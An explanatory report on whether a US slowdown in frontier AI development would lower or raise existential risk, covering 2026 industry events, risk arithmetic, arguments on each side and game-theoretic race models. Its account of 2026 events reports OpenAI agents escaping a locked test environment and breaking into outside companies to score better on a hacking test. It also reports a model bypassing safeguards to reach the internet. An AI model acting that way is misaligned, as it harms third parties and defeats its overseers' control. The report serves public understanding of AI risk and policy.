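# Would a US slowdown in frontier AI development reduce or increase existential risk?

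## What a slowdown would be, and how the question became urgent in 2026

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. As of 2026, four American companies build most of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their nearest foreign competitors are Chinese. That year, leaders of all four companies called for slower progress, which revived an old objection: if American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the world may get equally dangerous systems a little later, from developers who take less care or who answer to an authoritarian government. Whether a US slowdown would make a catastrophe more or less likely depends on facts about the technology, the race and China, and the evidence on some of these is thin.

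An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI might lead to one in four main ways. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue their own aims and resist correction. Someone could misuse AI to do enormous harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Rivalry over AI could bring the great powers to war, perhaps because one attacked another's data centres to stop it pulling ahead. And a government or small group that controlled the strongest systems could establish an authoritarian rule that nobody could ever overthrow, since it would no longer depend on the loyalty of soldiers and officials. People who fear all four can still disagree about whether the US should slow down, because a slowdown would affect the risks differently. It would leave more time to work out how to control AI, but if China kept going, it could also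 make an authoritarian state more likely to get the strongest systems first.

Frontier progress depends on research and on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. AI systems now do a growing part of the research. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he wrote as chief executive of Anthropic, says that this drastically accelerated progress in roughly the summer of 2026. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up progress by automating AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. Nobody knows how long it will last. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example in which it takes a year and a half at full speed to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually everything.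 In a takeoff that short, a few months' delay is a large share of the time available for safety work, and whoever is a few months ahead has much more capable AI.

### What slows down, and who does the slowing

A slowdown, which the companies prefer to call "pacing", means deliberately making frontier capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would. The AI Futures Project describes four forms it could take in US law.

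- A pause, the extreme case, stops all work that would make frontier models more capable, including models that never leave the company.
- A limit on research compute lets the work go on but obliges developers to spend most of their chips on something else, such as serving customers or doing safety research that they publish.
- A delay on the use of new models in AI research allows a company to train a stronger model and sell it, while its own researchers make do with an older one for some months.
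- A cap on assessed risk sets no speed at all: independent assessors estimate how likely a company's work is to end in catastrophe over the coming period, and the company has to stay below a ceiling.

A company can also adopt any of these by itself, and in 2026 two companies adopted short versions.

The public debate often confuses three very different kinds of slowdown. In the first, one leading company slows while its American competitors continue. Those competitors gain first, and the US lead over China shrinks only to the extent that the company was ahead of them. In the second, all US developers slow, under a law or an agreement, while China continues, so the US gives up some of its lead in exchange for extra time. In the third, both countries slow, which removes most of the worry about handing over the lead but creates the problem of checking that each side keeps its word.

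This report's question is about unilateral slowdowns, in which one company or the whole American industry slows while its rivals remain free to continue. A mutual slowdown matters here because a unilateral one might bring it about or prevent it. American restraint could persuade Beijing that Washington is serious, or it could give up the advantage that would have made Beijing willing to bargain. Amodei's September 2026 plan has a step for each of the three cases, single-company, industry-wide and mutual: his own company admits outside evaluators immediately, companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments seek terms with China. He adds that the steps need not come in strict order.

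A company that fears a competitor and a country that fears a rival have much the same reason not to slow down first. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the companies' position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. The remedies differ, however, because Congress can bind every American developer but not Chinese ones.

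### Measuring the lead and the danger

In any of these cases there is a leader, the developer or country with the most capable systems, and a follower close behind. The gap between them can be measured as the raw lead, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, or as the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to match the leader if the leader stopped. Suppose that an American company reaches a certain level of skill at programming in January and a Chinese company reaches it in July. In July the raw lead is six months. If the American company then stops advancing, the Chinese company must make the same progress that took the leader six months. It may well need longer, because it has fewer chips and no newer American models to learn from. If it catches up the following July, the catch-up time is twelve months. Catch-up time could also be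 shorter than the raw lead, if finding the right methods was the hard part and the methods have leaked.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw lead in the race between the two countries is about four to eight months, and that catching up would take about a year. If the lead is six months and each side moves at a steady speed, the follower needs twelve months to cover what the leader covered in six. A leader that halved its speed would therefore keep its lead, which would shrink only if it slowed further or stopped. The assumption of steady speeds is generous to the leader, because a follower moves faster when the leader keeps producing advances to copy. Still, the arithmetic explains why advocates of pacing object when opponents treat every slowdown as giving up the lead.

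Step risk is the danger of each advance to a stronger system, because a new model may have aims or abilities that its makers discover only by building it. State risk is the danger per month of having a system of a given capability. For as long as the system exists, someone may steal or misuse it, or it may escape its controls. A slowdown reduces step risk if developers use the time to understand one system before they build the next. But it can also lengthen exposure to state risk, since the world spends more months with systems that are already dangerous and not yet dependable.

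Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between state risk and step risk. If the state risk is *s* per month over *T* months, and each of *n* advances carries a step risk *p*, the chance of coming through safely is (1 − *s*)^*T* × (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the state risk is 1% a month and developers make four advances in a year at 5% each, the total risk is about 28%. If they take two years over the same four advances and reduce the step risk to 2%, the total is still about 28%, because the extra year of exposure offsets the gain from extra care. With a state risk of 0.2% a month, the same slowdown cuts the total from about 20% to 12%. Real state risk would not stay constant, because a month with a weak system is safer than a month with a strong one, so the effect of a slowdown also depends on when in the takeoff the extra months fall. An American slowdown also does not directly reduce the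 step risks that Chinese developers run.

### Events from 2023 to December 2026

The first well-known call for a slowdown came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Experts were more receptive to a conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable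 than people, until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates.

In 2026 alarm about AI spread to the industry itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to a series of disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development, and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its own code. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and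 reached the internet. They had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score better on a test of hacking skill. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI had lost control of its agents despite having strong reasons to prevent it.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers grant that AI could make the future dramatically better. They also say that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", they write, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and the tools for slowing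 everyone together do not exist. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On the day the letter was published, it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By the start of August there were 1,324 signatures, including that of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Willison (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Still, the signers were a small minority of staff. One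 count quoted by Mowshowitz, which uses LinkedIn figures for workforce size, puts them at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. He also points out that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The letter shows that many of the people closest to the technology take the danger seriously, but not whether they would support a unilateral American slowdown. Its signers asked for the means to slow down later and took no position on whether anyone should slow down now. The action they had in mind was international. Some of those who added comments thought a slowdown was already urgent, while others said they did not know whether one would ever be necessary.

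Meanwhile, OpenAI had briefly slowed down on its own. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the July break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By 2 September Anthropic had also held back some training, according to Fortune (2026), but neither company stopped entirely. That week, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged all frontier developers to set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement (New York State Assembly, 2026).

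On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned publicly. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, an informed personal judgement rather than a calculated figure. Newport quotes the estimate with some indignation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

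Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. The occasion was Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The only step he committed Anthropic to immediately was giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, while Amodei sought a waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could agree on further steps. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, as Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported. OpenAI also held back training of its most powerful models that month, after one of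 them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission.

On 30 November both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing in general. He again called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic would also wait 14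 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

A six-week delay is modest compared with a raw lead of four to eight months over China, and the 14-day wait is tiny. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a response from 2 December, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a motorist in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car. These delays are too short to have improved safety much, or to show whether a serious American slowdown would let China overtake the US.

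Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise each limit only after showing that the safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

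## The arguments for each answer

Much of the disagreement about a US slowdown is about three unknown probabilities. *L* is the risk of an existential catastrophe if the leader is first to build AI far more capable than people. *F* is the risk if the follower gets there first, and *q* is the chance that it does. The total risk is (1 − *q*) × *L* + *q* × *F*. Advocates of a slowdown mostly argue that it would reduce *L* by giving the leader time to take more care. Opponents mostly argue that it would raise *q*, and that *F* is much larger than *L*.

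To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a slowdown would cut *L* from 30% to 20% but raise *q* from 5% to 25%. The total risk would be 28.5% plus 5% of *F* without the slowdown, and 15% plus 25% of *F* with it. The slowdown therefore lowers the total risk if *F* is below 67.5% and raises it if *F* is above 67.5%. For example, it cuts the total from 31% to 27.5% if *F* is 50%, but raises it from 33% to 37.5% if *F* is 90%.

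The break-even point moves a long way when the other assumptions change. These cases are illustrative too:

| Change in *L* | Change in *q* | The slowdown lowers total risk if *F* is |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 5% to 25% | below 67.5% |
| 30% to 27% | 5% to 25% | below about 41% |
| 30% to 20% | 5% to 10% | any value |
| 90% to 80% | 5% to 25% | any value |
| 2% to 1% | 5% to 25% | below about 6% |

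Two people could agree completely about how far ahead the US is and still disagree about a slowdown. Someone who expects superintelligence to be disastrous whoever builds it has little reason to worry about another country taking the lead, and should welcome almost any delay that helps. The same delay should be opposed by someone who is confident that American developers will keep control of their systems and who mainly fears a dictatorship armed with AI.

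The formula holds *F* fixed, although a follower might take more care if the leader slowed down, or less if it saw a chance to win. It leaves out the possibility of war before either side finishes, and the state risk that builds up over the extra months. It also leaves out the chance that one side's restraint leads to an agreement, which could lower both *L* and *F*. It assumes that whichever side finishes first determines the outcome, and it counts extinction and permanent dictatorship as equally bad.

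### The case that a slowdown would lower the risk

Put as strongly as possible, the case runs as follows:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes time, and faster progress in capabilities leaves less of it.
2. Competition makes developers cut corners, so a leader that eases off relieves the pressure on its rivals.
3. A government that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI may go to war to prevent it, and a slower American advance would make that fear less acute.
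4. A country that has already slowed down is more credible when it asks others to do the same.
5. Therefore an American slowdown would lower existential risk, even if China did not join it at first.

Amodei makes the most concrete argument about what extra time would allow. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong in AI development. He thinks an extra year or two to learn from them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

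The usual reply is that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this argument fairly in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. Researchers need advanced systems to study, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and advanced systems can also do some of the research. Slowing capabilities might therefore slow safety work too. The argument is stronger against a long halt than against a slower pace. It is also weaker now than it was in 2023, because today's models already misbehave in ways that researchers do not fully understand.

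The claim that slowing down would ease competitive pressure is the weakest part of the case for a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that if Chinese companies are level with American ones or just behind, companies on both sides will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. If the US slowed down alone, China would get closer, which may increase the pressure. A slowdown would relieve the pressure only if China had been hurrying because it feared American dominance, rather than because it hoped to win.

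An AI race could lead to war if one state feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological superiority great enough to dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have in the past started preventive wars rather than let a rival gain such an advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. Still, the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the US and China might fight over anyway. A slowdown would reduce the danger only while the US stayed comfortably ahead, because the US would have the same motive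 to attack if China were about to overtake it.

The strongest argument for a unilateral pause treats it as an opening offer in a negotiation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if that failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as they could without losing. One objection is that a rival has less reason to make concessions in return for restraint it is already getting. But the US can end the pause if the rival makes none, and would lose only the part of its lead that it used up while waiting for an answer.

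### The case that it would raise the risk

People who argue that a slowdown would increase risk expect Chinese developers to continue at full speed. Those developers would gain on the American ones and might overtake them. The new leader would then be less careful, or would answer to a government that could use AI to make its rule permanent. The US would also have used up its lead before the stage when extra time is most valuable, and would have less to bargain with. If all this is right, a unilateral slowdown would raise existential risk even if it made American AI safer.

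There is some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards.

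However, this evidence concerns misuse. It does little to show which country's developers would be more likely to lose control of a much stronger system, and the worst known loss of control in 2026 happened at an American company. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. The evidence makes it likely that *F* is higher than *L*, but not that it is two or three times as high.

Even a government that avoided every accident could become a permanent dictatorship if, as Anthropic fears, AI meant it no longer needed people to enforce its rule. Rendall and colleagues agree that this fear is reasonable but add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. The danger therefore belongs in *L* as well, though a country with elections, courts and a free press has more ways to resist it.

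Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument about timing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks the danger is greatest if democracies and dictatorships are nearly level during takeoff, when AI is improving fastest, because both would be under too much pressure to be cautious. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it then by doing extra alignment work. A month of that work should be more useful during takeoff than now, because researchers would be working on systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

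That is a good argument for keeping some of the lead in reserve, but it relies on somebody eventually using it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced its pursuit of global dominance in AI and shown little concern for alignment. They also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. The temptation to press on would be strongest just when Aschenbrenner's plan requires restraint. Rivals might also have closed the gap by then through theft or imitation.

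Anthropic says that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the US has a large lead in capabilities. A country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal that stops its rival, but it also has more reason to suspect that the deal would keep it behind, and the leader has less reason to offer one. A large lead therefore makes an agreement more likely only if the US is visibly willing to give up some of it.

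Some opponents apply this argument to slowdowns of any size. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who said that whoever wins AI wins. But the effect on the US lead depends on how much development slows. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. It adds that most people who want an outright pause want a mutual one. The estimate answers the objection that ordinary safety rules would hand China the lead, but a slowdown long enough to transform safety research would reduce the US lead far more.

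### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's case for a lead

Amodei accepts most of the opposing case and still wants to slow down. In his September essay he agrees with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted and criticised in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

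The three steps of Amodei's plan follow from that limit. First, embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, would check whether a company was keeping its promises. Without them, no company could trust that another had slowed down. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate to slow down together, so that none lost customers by being careful. Third, successful talks with authoritarian governments would allow a slowdown longer than the American lead.

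On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO repeated more bluntly on X that the US industry should not pause unless China does too, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", but thought it worth trying. He thinks it more realistic that the two sides will slow for different reasons. Democracies would restrain their own companies while using security measures and export controls to hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

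Anthropic's May paper on those controls describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the US has closed the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, stopped them from distilling American models (training their own on the outputs), and encouraged democracies to adopt AI faster. Democracies are 12 to 24 months ahead, write the rules for the technology, and can discuss safety with China from a position of strength. In the other, the US has done none of this. Chinese companies have used American chips to catch up with or overtake American ones, and authoritarian governments shape the rules and automate repression.

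The paper and the plan are compatible if the US can build a lead now and use it later for safety work. Anthropic itself gives neck-and-neck competition as a reason for wanting a lead. But the US cannot use the same months for safety work and also keep them as a bargaining advantage. The paper also aims for a lead of a year or two by 2028, whereas the swarm that Amodei fears could arrive in 2027. If he is right about the danger, the US must start using its lead before it has finished building it.

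Lifland argues that the plan is too timid, because making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and the American lead is nowhere near that long. If he is right, Amodei's limit rules out any domestic slowdown long enough to be sufficient, and making the risk that small would depend on the agreement with China that Amodei thinks very unlikely. Lifland's estimate and Amodei's hope that a year or two would make a large difference are both judgements about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

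Bauschard objects to the limit from the other direction. He agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing it. A lead might be in hacking, robotics, weapons or the use of AI in factories, and having the best model is not enough to produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, engineers and energy. Bauschard also says that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that it would obey its government. Part of this criticism is mistaken, since the passage that Bauschard quotes mentions Chinese alignment failures before it mentions military domination. The point about drones is stronger. A lead of a few months in models matters militarily only if a country can turn it into usable weapons before the other side catches up,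 or if takeoff is so fast that a few months is a very large gap.

Other critics think the hostility to China is itself dangerous. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine export controls with an eventual agreement. The controls gain time, but they also give Beijing grounds to see American calls for restraint as an attempt to hold China down.

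Some commentators raise a different objection, that Anthropic's paper overvalues having the best model. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire argues that a Chinese model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost would win far more business than a slightly better American one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. Anthropic does count adoption at home and sales abroad as separate fronts in the competition. For existential risk, market share matters less than who first has systems that could escape control or overpower a state, and those would probably be the most capable systems.

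### Arguments against racing at all

Several scholars reject the assumption that the US gains by being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the view that a country should make speed its main aim, to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. They identify four assumptions behind this view: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. If all four hold, the country and its rival seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma, with each better off racing whatever the other does.

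In their first objection, they grant all of this but argue that racing is still far more dangerous than its supporters admit. They list five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Three are the familiar dangers of takeover by misaligned AI, world domination by whoever controls AGI, and preventive war. The other two are more gradual. A series of disruptions could wear societies down until they collapsed, or competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humans no longer governed, even though each system did what its users wanted.

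These dangers depend on different assumptions, so doubt about one gives little reason to doubt the others. To use invented numbers, five independent dangers of 5% each give a combined risk of about 23%. Solving technical alignment would remove only part of that risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else and whether rivals are certain to race. They think a country can influence whether its rivals race through deterrence and offers of cooperation, and they conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

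Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of a race: the US might lose it, it might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. A country that was falling behind might also hand nuclear decisions to AI to react faster. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way. They recommend joint safety research, which would make whoever came first more likely to know how to align its system. That would lower *F* in the formula, and the US could share much of its safety research without slowing down.

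Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and deny that there is a race to win. The two American law professors say that military competition in AI has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that the leader's advances often speed up the follower. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or cripple its rival, which they call a moral abomination. If they are right, the US lead is worth little, and losing some of it would do little harm. Anthropic partly agrees, saying in its own paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

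The main exception is an AI that can rapidly improve itself, because then a lead of months might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson reply that improvements usually bring diminishing returns, and that chips, industry and electricity would limit the leader until others caught up. They published in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer. That acceleration could still run into these limits, but it makes it harder to assume that a temporary lead would be harmless. They also argue that building superintelligence before anyone can align it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". That argument still applies if takeoff is fast, because it concerns how high *L* is.

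All three works are more persuasive against racing than in favour of a unilateral slowdown. They undermine the idea that every month of lead is worth almost any risk. But a country can refuse to make speed its main aim and still advance quickly, and Arbel and Tokson think that an American lead has some value.

### When one company slows down alone

When only one American company slows down, its American competitors gain first. In defending Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic stopped for half a year, OpenAI or Google would probably take or extend the lead.

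The same formula applies if *F* instead stands for the risk when a domestic competitor finishes first. Suppose, for illustration, that the most careful company has an even chance of finishing first, with *L* at 30% and *F* at 35%. The total risk is 32.5%. If the company slows down enough to cut *L* to 25%, but the chance that a competitor finishes first rises to 80%, the total is 33%. The total barely changes because the safer company is now less likely to finish first. With a more reckless competitor, the slowdown would raise the total risk substantially.

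Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic should not pause unilaterally either, according to a report by Yang (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews. Leicht says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that even if most companies agreed to slow down, a single major developer that refused would leave almost as much risk as before.

The problem with this reasoning is that any company can use it. If each of the four leading American companies believes it is the most careful, each has a safety reason to keep going. Outsiders have cause to be suspicious when a company judges its own case, especially with money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that unregulated competition is likely to lead to terrible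 outcomes, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Restraint by one company can still help if others copy it. OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, a step that did little to weaken either company's position. Some measures also improve safety without much delay. According to Yang, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring. But a long pause gives competitors a stronger reason each week to carry on and take the lead. According to Leicht, removing that incentive would require companies to agree on what counts as a paced advance and on how to check compliance. The government would also have to allow the coordination and then write it into law, so that no developer could gain by defecting.

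## What game theory says about racing and restraint

Whether a developer gains by defecting from a slowdown depends on what it would win, how bad a catastrophe would be and how its rivals would respond. Game theorists represent these factors in a model that specifies the players, their choices and a numerical payoff for each outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race. But if a catastrophe is bad enough, each side may prefer to stop if the other does too, and the leader may even prefer to stop alone. Because the payoffs are assumed rather than measured, the models can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they can show what someone has to believe about AI and rivals to favour racing or restraint.

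### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

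A safe victory is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. With μ at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
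|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with many competitors it probably will not. Enmity between teams also raises the risk, because it makes beating the others more valuable. Knowledge of capabilities can raise it too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, a strong team with a close rival has to take risks as well. There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, for example, it is safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

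The version with public information applies directly to a leader that slows alone. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level more than Δ lower, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The follower therefore gives up as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. At full enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ without being overtaken, which is Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a level twice as high, because the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win by taking so large a risk.

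The rules also determine what happens if the leader goes past that limit, a case Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 in equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If it openly insisted on complete safety instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the risk would fall to about 30%. The leader would never choose this, since it would certainly lose, but anyone who cared only about accidents would welcome it. If the follower failed to notice the slowdown, it would still take no precautions, and would win and certainly cause a disaster. A unilateral slowdown in this model is therefore very dangerous if it is secret and fairly safe if it is visible, provided that a rival's safe victory is not itself a catastrophe.

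*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model of the same general kind. In it, firms race if the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Competition can thus push profit-seeking companies into a project that each would be better off without.

### When the leader might lose anyway

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Each state's net performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety, but its chance of winning is now *e*^(*mk*) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where *e* is the mathematical constant. The number *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is near zero, the race is almost a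 coin toss, and when it is very large, a state with even a slight advantage is almost certain to win.

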